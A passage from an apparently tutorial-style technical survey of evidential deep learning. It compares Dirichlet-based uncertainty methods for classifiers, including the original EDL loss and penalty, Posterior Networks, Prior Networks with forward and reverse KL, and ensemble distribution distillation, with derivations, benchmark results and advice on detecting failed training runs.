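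The squared-error loss has the opposite weakness when there are many classes. For an image without evidence, whose Dirichlet is flat, the slope of this loss with respect to the correct class's evidence is −0.19 with ten classes but only −0.02 with 100. The slope of the log loss is −0.90 with ten classes and −0.99 with 100, and that of expected cross-entropy is about −1.6 in both cases. With 100 classes, the squared-error slope is therefore about 50 times smaller than the log-loss slope, which probably contributed to the low CIFAR-100 accuracies that Pandey and Yu measured with squared error.

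### The penalty on evidence for wrong classes

None of these losses reliably removes evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to treat a large circular stroke as evidence for the digit 0. Some 6s contain the same stroke. If such 6s are rare, weakening the link between the stroke and 0 would lower the loss on them but raise it on many 0s, so the network keeps producing evidence for 0 when given those 6s.

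Their remedy is to add a penalty that ignores the correct class. It uses masked parameters α̃ₖ, which equal 1 for the correct class and αₖ for every other class, and measures how far the resulting Dirichlet is from the flat one:

KL = ln[ Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) Πₖ Γ(α̃ₖ)) ] + Σₖ (α̃ₖ − 1)(ψ(α̃ₖ) − ψ(S̃))

where S̃ is the sum of the masked parameters. For (41, 1, …, 1) with the first class correct, masking leaves ten ones and the penalty is zero. If the second class is correct, the 41 remains and the penalty is 13.4. Smaller amounts of wrong evidence are also expensive, since one unit costs 0.37 and five units cost 2.8. The expected squared error can never exceed 2, so at full weight the penalty easily outweighs the data.

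That imbalance is a problem early in training, when the network misclassifies most images. Removing all their evidence would be the quickest way to lower the total loss, and the network might never learn to classify them. Sensoy and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty by min(1, t/10), where t is the epoch number (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The penalty reaches full weight at the tenth epoch, which gives the network time to find the right classes before then.

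The right weight also depends on the number of classes. Forty units of wrong evidence incur a penalty of 13.4 with ten classes and about 37 with 1,000, while the squared error is still at most 2. *probly* (2026) accordingly raises the weight to 1 over 100 epochs for CIFAR-10, but only to 0.01 over five epochs for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

As a side effect, the penalty pushes the network towards zero evidence on ambiguous images, even when the right answer is one of two classes with even odds. Suppose a scrawled digit could equally well be a 0 or a 6, and the network assigns 20 units of evidence to each. Whichever label the image carries, the squared-error loss is 0.53 and the penalty is 8.8, whereas a flat Dirichlet, with no evidence for any class, has a total loss of only 0.98. Sensoy and colleagues wanted evidence to shrink to zero for any image that the network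 can't classify correctly, so high vacuity can be a sign of a difficult image as well as an unfamiliar one.

Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, trained an evidential classifier on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clear digits with deliberately ambiguous ones, and then tested it on pictures of clothing. The epistemic uncertainty of the ambiguous digits overlapped substantially with that of the clothing, and some clear digits also had high uncertainty.

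### What the original classifier achieved

Sensoy and colleagues tested their classifier with versions of LeNet. On MNIST it was 99.3% accurate, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary softmax network. They also trained it on five of the CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). There it reached 83%, compared with 76% for the softmax network and 84% for both Monte Carlo dropout and the best Bayesian network. These figures count totally uncertain predictions as errors. When the researchers rejected predictions above an uncertainty threshold and gradually lowered the threshold, accuracy on the remaining images rose to 100%.

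The OOD inputs were notMNIST images of letters for the digit classifier and images from the other five classes for the five-class CIFAR classifier. The uncertainty measure was the entropy of the predictive mean, which allowed comparison with methods that have no Dirichlet output. In both tests, the evidential classifier's predictions were closer to maximum entropy than those of dropout, the ensemble and the Bayesian networks.

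The original evidence for OOD detection consists of curves for unfamiliar images only, without summary figures. A classifier that was unsure about everything would also do well on these curves, so they don't show how well a threshold would separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured this separation for classifiers trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used AUROC, the percentage of random pairs in which the OOD image has higher uncertainty than the familiar one, so 50 is chance. Whether the original evidential method beat an ordinary softmax classifier depended on the kind of unfamiliar image. It scored 82.6 to softmax's 72.7 on CIFAR-100 images, but 80.4 to softmax's 83.8 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

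### Posterior Networks

In the original method, nothing limits the evidence a network can produce for inputs far from its training data. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, tried to impose such a limit through the output layer. An encoder network first maps the input x to a short list of features z, a point in what they call the latent space. For each class, the model then estimates how densely the training examples of that class occupy the region around z. The concentration parameters are

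αₖ = 1 + Nₖ · q(z | k)

where Nₖ is the number of training examples in class k and q(z | k) is the estimated density. If a class has 5,000 training images and its density at z is 0.02, it receives 100 units of evidence.

The density comes from a normalising flow, which reshapes a simple distribution through a series of invertible steps. It always integrates to one over the latent space, so the total evidence for class k is Nₖ. A high density around the training examples therefore forces a low density elsewhere. Far from the training examples, every αₖ approaches one and the Dirichlet becomes flat, even though training included no OOD inputs.

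The encoder and the flows train together on the loss

ψ(S) − ψ(αᵧ) − λ · H(α)

where H(α) is the differential entropy of the Dirichlet. Subtracting the entropy is equivalent, up to a constant, to adding a KL penalty that pulls all the evidence towards zero, including the evidence for the correct class. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, show what the weight λ does in losses of this form. Minimising the loss for one labelled example matches a Bayesian update in which the label counts as 1/λ observations. The best Dirichlet therefore has 1/λ units of evidence for the correct class and none for the others. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.00001, which allows 100,000 units. The entropy term therefore barely restrains evidence, and the fixed total of each density has to do most of the work.

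One test of the Posterior Network used Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 measurements per example, with two of its 11 classes removed to serve as out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The Posterior Network's area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) was 89, compared with 51 for an ensemble and 33 and 38 for two kinds of Prior Network. A perfect AUPR is 100, and the chance level depends on the mix of familiar and OOD inputs. The Prior Networks were at a disadvantage because their only training outliers were random noise.

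The results on photographs were weaker. The strength S, which is what the Dirichlet adds to an ordinary classifier, was worse at detecting house numbers than the highest class probability from the same networks. With four different encoders trained on CIFAR-10, strength gave AUPR scores between 58 and 78, while the highest class probability gave scores between 72 and 80 and was better with every encoder. Strength was at least as good as the highest class probability at detecting images with pixel values up to 255 times too large, where both scored above 90.

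Training can also fail outright. When Charpentier and colleagues trained the flows after the encoder, without batch normalisation between them, accuracy on Sensorless Drive was 15%. Adding batch normalisation, which keeps the average and spread of each feature steady, raised accuracy to 98%. They explain that it helps the encoder's outputs fall where the flows have some density. The scale of the latent space also affects the amount of evidence, since halving all distances in ten dimensions multiplies every density, and so all the evidence, by 1,024. Latent spaces with too many dimensions also reduced performance, and Yoon and Kim identify density estimation in high dimensions as the method's main difficulty.

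A more basic limit is that the guarantee applies to the latent space, not the images. An unfamiliar image gets little evidence only if the encoder places it far from the training examples. Because the encoder learns features that separate the known classes, it may discard the details that make an image unfamiliar.

### Later changes to the loss and the output

Most later methods keep a single forward pass and change the loss, the output distribution or both.

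| Method | Output distribution | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original EDL (2018) | Dirichlet, αₖ = eₖ + 1 | expected squared error + KL penalty on wrong evidence |
| I-EDL (2023) | Dirichlet, αₖ = eₖ + 1 | squared error weighted towards classes with little evidence + KL penalty on wrong evidence + a term against excessive evidence |
| Relaxed-EDL (2023) | Dirichlet, αₖ = eₖ + W/K | squared error of the predictive mean |
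| Flexible EDL (2025) | mixture of K Dirichlets | expected squared error + squared error of the mixture weights |
| Variational EDL (2026) | Dirichlet, αₖ = eₖ + 1, with a cap on evidence | expected squared error + KL penalty on all evidence |

I-EDL multiplies each class's part of the squared-error loss by the derivative of ψ at αₖ. This weight is 1.64 for a class with no evidence and 0.025 for a class with 40 units, so classes with little evidence dominate the training. Relaxed-EDL drops the variance part of the loss because, according to Gao and colleagues, it encourages overconfidence. Without the variance part, changing the adjustable prior weight W has the same effect on the predictive mean and vacuity as multiplying all the evidence by a constant. Any benefit from tuning W must therefore come mainly from its effect on the course of training.

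Flexible EDL replaces the Dirichlet with a distribution that can have several peaks. The network outputs concentration parameters α, mixture weights wₖ that sum to one, and a positive number τ. The distribution over class probabilities is

Σₖ wₖ · Dir(α with τ added to αₖ)

A softmax produces the weights, and the second part of the loss trains them directly on the labels. The predictive mean is a weighted average of α/S and the softmax output. If τ = 1 and wₖ = αₖ/S, the mixture reduces to an ordinary Dirichlet.

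With three classes, α = (1, 1, 1), τ = 20 and weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), the distribution is an equal mixture of Dir(21, 1, 1) and Dir(1, 21, 1), with one peak near each of two corners. Its predictive mean is (0.48, 0.48, 0.04), the same as that of the single-peaked Dir(11, 11, 1). Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty as the summed variance of the class probabilities, which is 0.385 for the mixture, 0.023 for the single-peaked Dirichlet and 0.167 for the flat Dirichlet.

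These numbers make a two-peaked output hard to interpret. Two peaks, one near each class, describe a digit that is certainly one or the other, with uncertainty only about which. If people would label an image as a 7 half the time and a 9 the other half, the right description is a single peak midway between the two classes. Yoon and Kim nevertheless present two peaks as a better description of the ambiguity of a 9 that resembles a 7. They acknowledge that their measures don't fully separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, although on Dirty-MNIST epistemic uncertainty rose from clear digits to ambiguous digits to clothing.

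On the same dataset, flexible EDL was 84.3% accurate and had an AUPR of 99.8 for detecting clothing. The original EDL scored 77.4% and 92.2, and an ordinary softmax network 83.9% and 98.1. When Yoon and Kim fixed τ and the weights so that the output was an ordinary Dirichlet, their method still scored 83.3% and 97.9. Most of the improvement over the original EDL therefore came from their other changes: using an exponential output, dropping the KL penalty and adding spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input.

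The gains were larger on harder datasets. Trained on CIFAR-100, flexible EDL reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 45.9% for the original EDL. Trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had very few images, flexible EDL reached 63.7% and the original 42.6%. The extra outputs slowed prediction by only 1.3% on CIFAR-10.

Variational EDL addresses a gap in the original penalty, which uses masking to exempt the correct class and so lets the evidence for that class grow without limit. Tang and colleagues argue that this growth comes from larger features and weights in the network. An ordinary last layer's score depends on the feature vector's size as well as its direction, so any image that strongly activates the network can receive a lot of evidence, even if it resembles no class.

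They make two changes. The KL penalty applies to the unmasked parameters, and the last layer compares only directions:

eₖ = softplus(γ · (cos(z, rₖ) − c))

Here z is the feature vector, rₖ is a learned prototype for class k, and γ and c are learned numbers. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the evidence can't exceed softplus(γ(1 − c)). But this cap can rise during training if γ grows, so the KL penalty still matters.

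The penalty's weight β largely determines how much evidence the network outputs. For a ten-class problem and a single labelled image, the loss is lowest at about 38 units of evidence for the correct class if β is 0.01, and at about a third of a unit if β is 0.5. Tang and colleagues give 0.5 as their CIFAR-10 setting but elsewhere list candidate values no higher than 0.1, so the strength of their penalty is unclear.

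The KL penalty and the cosine layer both improved results on CIFAR-10. Without either, accuracy was 66.9% and the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 33. The KL penalty alone raised these to 73.9% and 83, the cosine layer alone to 80.3% and 82, and the two together to 92.3% and 94. Tang and colleagues also claim to prove that adding exactly 1 to the evidence is optimal. Their error bound shrinks as the added number gets smaller, but they assume the number can't be below 1, so the optimum is just the smallest value they allow. Liu and colleagues cite a recommendation to set W to a small constant such as 2, which for ten classes would add only 0.2 to each parameter.

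Two sets of experiments allow a comparison of the main methods. Both use CIFAR-10 for training and images of house numbers as OOD inputs, but their networks and detection measures differ.

| Method | Accuracy (Yoon and Kim) | AUPR (Yoon and Kim) | Accuracy (Tang and colleagues) | AUROC (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | – | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Ensemble of five networks | – | – | 91.1 | 87.3 |
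| Original EDL | 83.6 | 79.1 | 82.0 | 80.4 |
| I-EDL | 89.2 | 83.0 | 87.3 | 85.2 |
| Relaxed-EDL | 90.1 | 85.0 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| Flexible EDL | 91.2 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 82.2 |
| Variational EDL | – | – | 92.3 | 93.6 |

The most consistent finding is that I-EDL and Relaxed-EDL beat the original in both comparisons. The newest methods are harder to rank. Flexible EDL came first in its inventors' comparison but second to last among the evidential methods in the other. Yoon and Kim took their CIFAR-10 baseline figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. Tang and colleagues' softmax network reached only 82.9% accuracy. Pandey and Yu had trained evidential classifiers to about 95% on the same dataset, so better training might have narrowed the gaps.

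### Choosing a method and recognising a bad run

An ordinary softmax network with the same architecture and schedule is a sensible baseline to train first, because several evidential methods have failed to beat one. For about ten well-separated classes, the original squared-error loss with a warm-up is a reasonable choice. With 100 or more classes, a logarithmic loss pushes the correct class much more strongly than squared error does, and any KL penalty on wrong evidence needs a much smaller weight.

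If classes overlap, the original penalty at full weight is a poor choice because it removes evidence from ambiguous images. Relaxed-EDL avoids that penalty and is simple to implement. Flexible EDL also avoids it, but its two-peaked outputs need careful interpretation. Posterior Networks suit data with a modest number of informative features, where density estimation is more reliable. Variational EDL is worth trying when the network produces high evidence for meaningless inputs, although its results still need independent confirmation.

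With any method, average accuracy can hide a failed run. If the evidence for an image is stuck at zero, its Dirichlet stays flat, which gives an expected squared error of 0.98 with ten classes and almost exactly 1 with 100, or a log loss of ln K. If many images stay at that value and the KL penalty is close to zero, the network has stopped learning from them. The builder should also count the training images with vacuity above 0.99. Lowering the penalty, extending the warm-up or changing the evidence function may help. Large differences between repeated runs are another warning sign. In Yoon and Kim's experiments, the original EDL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

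When evidence runs away, the median strength S keeps rising from epoch to epoch after accuracy on held-out images has levelled off. One check is to feed the network random noise and images from an unrelated dataset, then compare their strength with that of ordinary test images. If the unrelated images have the higher strength, AUROC falls below 50 and a threshold on uncertainty will reject the wrong inputs. This happened when Tang and colleagues trained the original EDL on microscope images of blood cells. Its AUROC was 31 for images of colorectal tissue, 43 for kidney cells and 15 for abdominal scans, even though it classified 83% of the blood cells correctly.

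## Training towards chosen Dirichlet targets

The losses in the previous section score a Dirichlet against a label and let training determine its strength S. For a Prior Network, the designer instead chooses a complete Dirichlet as the target for every training input. Each class has a sharp target, and the flat Dirichlet is the target for outliers, a second set of training inputs that belong to none of the classes. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) identifies this explicit outlier set as the difference between Prior Networks and evidential deep learning.

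### The targets and the loss

In the 2019 version by Malinin and Gales, the target for an image of class y has these parameters:

- β + 1 for class y
- 1 for every other class

The designer sets β by hand, often to 100. With three classes, the target for class 1 is then Dir(101, 1, 1). For outliers, the designer sets β to zero, which gives the flat Dirichlet, Dir(1, 1, 1). In evidential terms, β is the amount of evidence that a label provides.

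Training minimises a sum of two averages:

L = average over familiar inputs of KL(sharp target, prediction) + γ · average over outliers of KL(flat target, prediction)

The weight γ sets how much the outliers count. The KL divergence between two Dirichlets with parameters a and c has a closed form, where A is the sum of the aₖ:

KL(Dir(a) ‖ Dir(c)) = ln B(c) − ln B(a) + Σₖ (aₖ − cₖ)(ψ(aₖ) − ψ(A))

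In the 2018 version, Malinin and Gales chose the target's strength and mean separately. They moved a little probability from the correct class to the others, because a target with all its probability at one corner of the simplex is very hard to train towards. The parameters equal to 1 in the 2019 target have the same effect.

The same β gives a less confident target when there are more classes. With β = 100, the target's predictive mean for the correct class is 101/110, or 0.92, with ten classes, but 0.51 with 100 classes and 0.34 with 200. Keeping it at 0.92 with 100 classes requires a β of about 1,110.

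### Forward and reverse KL divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric. In 2018, Malinin and Gales used the "forward" divergence, KL(T ‖ Q), where T is the target and Q is the prediction. It averages ln(T/Q) over draws from T, so it is large if Q has low density anywhere that T has a lot of probability. In 2019 they argued for the "reverse" divergence, KL(Q ‖ T), which averages ln(Q/T) over draws from Q.

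The two directions lead to different results when the same kind of input appears with different labels. Suppose there are three classes, β is 100, and an input belongs to class 1 half the time and class 2 the other half. The targets are T₁ = Dir(101, 1, 1) and T₂ = Dir(1, 101, 1), and training minimises the average divergence between the predicted Dirichlet and these two targets.

For forward KL, the prediction appears only in the average of ln Q over draws from T₁ and T₂. Pooling these draws gives

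½ KL(T₁ ‖ Q) + ½ KL(T₂ ‖ Q) = KL(½T₁ + ½T₂ ‖ Q) + constant

The effective target is therefore a mixture with one peak near the class 1 corner and another near the class 2 corner, which is a shape no single Dirichlet has.

For reverse KL, the logarithms of the targets are averaged instead, which amounts to multiplying their densities and taking the square root:

½ KL(Q ‖ T₁) + ½ KL(Q ‖ T₂) = KL(Q ‖ T) + constant, where T is proportional to √(T₁T₂)

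Since T₁ is proportional to p₁¹⁰⁰ and T₂ to p₂¹⁰⁰, T is proportional to p₁⁵⁰p₂⁵⁰. T is therefore Dir(51, 51, 1), whose parameters are the averages of the two targets' parameters. It has one narrow peak midway between the two classes, as the target for a familiar but ambiguous input should.

The table shows the Dirichlet that minimises each loss for this input, with the outlier target for comparison.

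| | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Outlier target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration parameters | (51, 51, 1) | (0.28, 0.28, 0.17) | (1, 1, 1) |
| S | 103 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Predictive mean | (0.50, 0.50, 0.01) | (0.39, 0.39, 0.23) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| Mutual information | 0.009 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Differential entropy | −5.2 | −4.3 | −0.7 |

To cover two corners of the simplex, a Dirichlet needs parameters below one, which also put probability at the third corner. The forward-KL prediction therefore gives a probability of 0.23 to a class that never occurs for this input. The prediction's mutual information is more than twice that of the outlier target, so a threshold on mutual information would reject a familiar ambiguous input before an unfamiliar one. Differential entropy still correctly ranks the unfamiliar input as more uncertain.

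A 2018 experiment shows the same pattern. Malinin and Gales added strong random noise to MNIST digits, in both training and testing, and used a forward-KL Prior Network to separate the digits from equally noisy characters from other alphabets. Differential entropy had an AUROC of 99.8. Mutual information had an AUROC of 22.3, far below chance, so it was usually higher for the digits. In 2019 they compared forward and reverse KL on three overlapping clusters of points, with outliers in a thin shell around them. With forward KL, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the data. With reverse KL, it was low throughout the data and high outside it.

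Reverse KL also connects Prior Networks to the methods that use only labels. Written out for one labelled image, the reverse-KL loss is

β · (ψ(S) − ψ(αᵧ)) + KL(Q ‖ flat Dirichlet) + constant

The first term is β times the expected cross-entropy, and the second penalises all evidence. Dividing both terms by β gives the Posterior Network loss with λ = 1/β. So on familiar images, a Prior Network with β = 100 minimises the same function as a Posterior Network with λ = 0.01, although their output layers differ. The loss is lowest at a strength of S = β + K, however ambiguous the label is, so the designer effectively fixes the strength for familiar inputs by choosing β.

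Where familiar inputs and outliers overlap, reverse KL also averages the parameters of their targets. Where both are equally common, the combined target is Dir(51, 1, 1) when γ is 1 and about Dir(10, 1, 1) when γ is 10. A large γ therefore lowers the strength for familiar images that resemble outliers.

### Effect on classification accuracy

Malinin and Gales compared the two directions using VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and the same targets for both. They trained each kind of network five times from different random starting weights and added no other loss. They used no outliers when training on MNIST and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), so those results test only the sharp targets. The figures are percentages of test images misclassified.

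| Dataset | Ordinary network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | – | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 41.7 | – | 40.3 | 36.9 |

The network trained with reverse KL matched or slightly beat the ordinary network on every dataset, while training with forward KL nearly doubled the error on CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales describe training with forward KL as difficult on the two datasets with 100 or more classes, and report no figures for it there. Their 2018 network reached 8.5% error on CIFAR-10 with forward KL, but only with an added cross-entropy loss, so reverse KL mainly removes the need for that extra loss.

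Ambiguous labels probably don't explain the whole gap, because most CIFAR-10 photographs have an obvious class. A second explanation comes from Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, who analysed the gradients of both losses. Their formulas can be applied to a ten-class network at the start of training, when its output is flat, with β = 100:

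- **Forward KL:** the gradient is −2.7 for the correct class's score and +2.4 for each wrong one, so the nine wrong classes together have eight times the weight of the correct one.
- **Reverse KL:** the gradient is −154 for the correct class and +10.5 for each wrong one, so the wrong classes together have about 0.6 times its weight.

With 100 classes, the ratio rises to 15 for forward KL and stays at 0.6 for reverse KL. Most of each forward KL update therefore goes towards lowering the scores of unlikely classes, and the imbalance gets worse as classes are added.

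### Choosing the outliers

A network trained with the flat target learns only about the outliers it sees in training. Malinin and Gales acknowledged in 2018 that the true distribution of unfamiliar inputs is unknown, so a builder needs a substitute. For MNIST they generated images with a simple statistical model of the digits, increasing its variance to produce images at the edge of the digit distribution. For colour photographs they used a different dataset as the outliers. Kopetzki and colleagues used pictures of clothing as outliers for MNIST and held out one class as outliers for tables of measurements. They note that such measurements have no upper or lower limit, so no outlier set can represent everything outside the training data. In 2019 Malinin and Gales tried adversarial images as the outliers.

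The results were good with suitable outliers. The next table gives AUROC percentages for three sets of unfamiliar images, including LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, and mutual information was the uncertainty measure.

| Model | SVHN | LSUN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 89.5 | 93.2 | 90.3 |
| Forward-KL Prior Network | 97.8 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
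| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 98.2 | 95.7 | 95.7 |

The ensemble was trained without outliers, so these figures compare different training data as well as different methods. This doesn't affect the reverse-KL network's lead over the forward-KL network, since both were trained with the same outliers.

The results were much less consistent when the familiar images came from CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. The next table combines the 2019 results with those from *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019). All the Prior Networks used reverse KL, and the figures are again AUROC percentages for mutual information.

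| Familiar images | Outliers in training | Unfamiliar images in the test | Prior Network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN | 100.0 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 57.8 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 72.7 | 81.7 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 78.8 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 59.5 | 69.3 |

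The CIFAR-100 network separated LSUN perfectly but was barely better than chance on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble reached 76.5. Malinin and Gales blame the failure on the classifier's limited accuracy and the choice of outliers, not on the loss. The TinyImageNet network, trained with CIFAR-10 outliers, separated CIFAR-100 perfectly but did badly on LSUN.

These results suggest that the networks learned to recognise which collection an image came from. TinyImageNet pictures have to be shrunk to the size of CIFAR images, which may leave traces that distinguish them from CIFAR photographs regardless of what they show. A network that relied on such traces would give high uncertainty to other shrunken photographs and low uncertainty to an unfamiliar object in a CIFAR-style picture. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, but it accounts for both the perfect scores and the failures.

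A related problem is that a network can learn to reject outliers that are too easy, such as the random noise in the Sensorless Drive test, without learning anything about the boundary of the familiar classes.

A high AUROC can also reflect a distinction that the user doesn't care about. The 2018 digit network separated MNIST from Semeion with an AUROC of 99.7, compared with 92.9 for an ordinary network. But Semeion also consists of handwritten digits, which differ from MNIST's mainly in lacking a blank margin. A user who wants to classify digits might prefer a network that accepted them.

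Tests should use unfamiliar images from a different source than the training outliers, including some that closely resemble the familiar images in style. If the AUROC is near 100 on some test sets and near 50 on others, the network has probably learned a shortcut.

Outlier training can also make a classifier underconfident. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it was 37.9 percentage points for the Prior Network trained with CIFAR-10 as outliers and 9.3 for an ordinary network. They suggest that the flat target made the network underconfident. The sharp target may also have contributed, because with 100 classes and β = 100 it corresponds to a confidence of only 0.51, well below the network's accuracy of 72%. The Prior Network's uncertainty was also less effective than an ordinary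 network's for detecting misclassified images.

### Distilling an ensemble

Hand-set targets are a substitute for information that labels don't contain, namely how much the class probabilities for an input could plausibly vary. An ensemble provides an estimate of this variation. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* describes how to transfer it to a single Dirichlet network:

1. Train many ordinary networks from different random starting weights. The image experiments used 100.
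2. Run every training image through all of them and store the resulting lists of class probabilities.
3. Train one new network to output the Dirichlet under which the stored lists are most probable.

With M stored lists π⁽¹⁾, …, π⁽ᴹ⁾ for an image, the loss is

L = ln B(α) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1) · (average over m of ln πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾)

This is equivalent to forward KL, but it avoids the earlier problem with ambiguous inputs. If an input belongs to class 1 half the time and class 2 the other half, well-trained ensemble members should all output something close to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Their outputs then form a single cluster, so the best-fitting Dirichlet is narrow. Malinin and Gales point out that forward KL is a sensible choice whenever such samples of class probabilities are available for each input.

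Training is difficult at first because the ensemble's lists of probabilities are mostly near the corners of the simplex, while the new network's Dirichlet is concentrated near the centre. Malinin and colleagues brought them closer by dividing all scores by a "temperature", which starts at 10. For scores of 10, 0 and 0, this lowers the first class's softmax probability from 0.9999 to 0.58. On CIFAR-10, they held the temperature at 10 for 30 epochs, reduced it to 1 over the next 30 and kept it there for the last 30. They could not train the networks on any of the three image datasets without this step.

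In the table, "extra images" means that the distillation set also included CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 network and CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-100 network. The Prior Networks used the same extra images as outliers. AUROC measures how well predictive entropy (for the single network) or mutual information (for the rest) separates familiar images from TinyImageNet images.

| Model | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
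|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 8.0 | 88.9 | 30.4 | 70.5 | 9.3 |
| Ensemble of 100 | 6.2 | 91.4 | 26.3 | 81.7 | 1.2 |
| Distilled Dirichlet | 7.3 | 88.8 | 27.9 | 77.2 | 4.9 |
| Distilled, with extra images | 6.9 | 90.6 | 28.0 | 80.5 | 5.6 |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 7.5 | 95.8 | 28.0 | 72.7 | 37.9 |

The distilled network kept part of the ensemble's accuracy advantage and, with extra images, nearly all of its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. The Prior Network was better at detection on CIFAR-10, where its training outliers suited the test, and worse on CIFAR-100. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes the same accuracy trade-off, in which hand-set targets give roughly the accuracy of a single network, typically below an ensemble's.

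A distilled network still needs training data from outside the familiar classes. On an artificial dataset with three spiral arms, the distilled network had patches of low epistemic uncertainty far from the training points, though the ensemble did not. Adding a ring of distant points, with the ensemble's outputs as targets, removed these patches. The extra inputs don't have to be classified as outliers. If the ensemble's members make similar predictions for one of them, its target is narrow, whereas a Prior Network would be trained towards a flat Dirichlet whether or not the predictions were similar.

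The Dirichlet also only approximates the distribution of the ensemble's predictions. On unfamiliar images, the members' predictions may form several clusters or a curved band, and the fitted Dirichlet must spread out to cover them. The distilled networks gave higher uncertainty than the ensemble on such images. This didn't harm detection, but Malinin and colleagues think the higher uncertainty explains why the networks failed to match the ensemble's calibration.

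With very many classes, the likelihood loss stops working. Ryabinin and colleagues could not get it to begin converging on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, or on a translation task with 40,000, because the least likely classes dominated the gradient. Their solution is to summarise the ensemble's outputs as one target Dirichlet and train towards it with reverse KL. If m is the average of the members' lists, the target parameters are mₖR + 1, where

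R = (K − 1) / (2 · average KL divergence from m to each member's list)

R shrinks as the members disagree more. Two members with outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) give R ≈ 43 and a target of about (22.6, 18.3, 5.3). If their outputs are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.1, 0.85, 0.05), R falls to 1.6 and the target is almost flat, at (1.8, 1.7, 1.1). Ryabinin and colleagues report that, on both tasks, networks trained this way outperformed ones trained from scratch and gave uncertainty estimates competitive with the ensemble's. However, the target can be no better than the ensemble. If all the members confidently make the same mistake, R is large and the new network learns to make that mistake with high strength.

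## Checking what the epistemic uncertainty measures

The evidence from a Dirichlet classifier should behave like a count of similar training examples. If it does, epistemic uncertainty will fall as the training set grows and will be higher for inputs that resemble little of the training data. Tests on unfamiliar images check only the second property. The training loss largely determines whether uncertainty falls with more data, and for the usual losses we can derive the answer mathematically.

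### A coin as the simplest classifier

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) reduces classification to predicting a coin toss. Heads and tails are the two classes, every input is the same, and the learner has to estimate the probability of heads from N flips. Images and network architecture no longer matter, so any fault in the reported uncertainty must come from the loss. A learner that represents epistemic uncertainty correctly would output a wide distribution over that probability after two flips and a narrow one after 2,000.

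Suppose the coin is fair and the learner has the right predictive mean, 0.5. The table shows the average loss per flip for three Dirichlet distributions with this mean.

| Concentration parameters | S | Log loss | Expected squared error | Expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.693 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| (10, 10) | 20 | 0.693 | 0.524 | 0.719 |
| (100, 100) | 200 | 0.693 | 0.502 | 0.696 |

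The log loss depends only on the predictive mean, so it doesn't fix the strength S. Adding one to the evidence makes both parameters at least one, so a predictive mean of 0.99 for heads requires an S of at least 100. S then rises because the coin is biased, however few flips the learner has seen.

For this coin, the expected squared error is 0.5 + 0.5/(S + 1). Both this error and the expected cross-entropy fall as S grows, and they are lowest when S is infinite and the Dirichlet has shrunk to a single point. A learner that has seen one head and one tail therefore minimizes its loss by putting all its probability on the coin being fair.

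Bengs and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They call a loss appropriate if the distribution that minimises it meets two conditions. Its average uncertainty must never rise as flips accumulate, and must fall at some stage. With unlimited flips, the distribution must shrink to a single point at the true probability. They proved that a loss is never appropriate if it averages a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, over the predicted distribution. The proof assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum and can report any distribution, not only a Dirichlet. The minimising distribution is then always a single point at the observed share of heads, even after one flip, so its uncertainty is zero from the start and can't fall.

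A simple argument extends the problem to other losses. If a share f of the flips were heads, the average training loss is

f · L(α, heads) + (1 − f) · L(α, tails)

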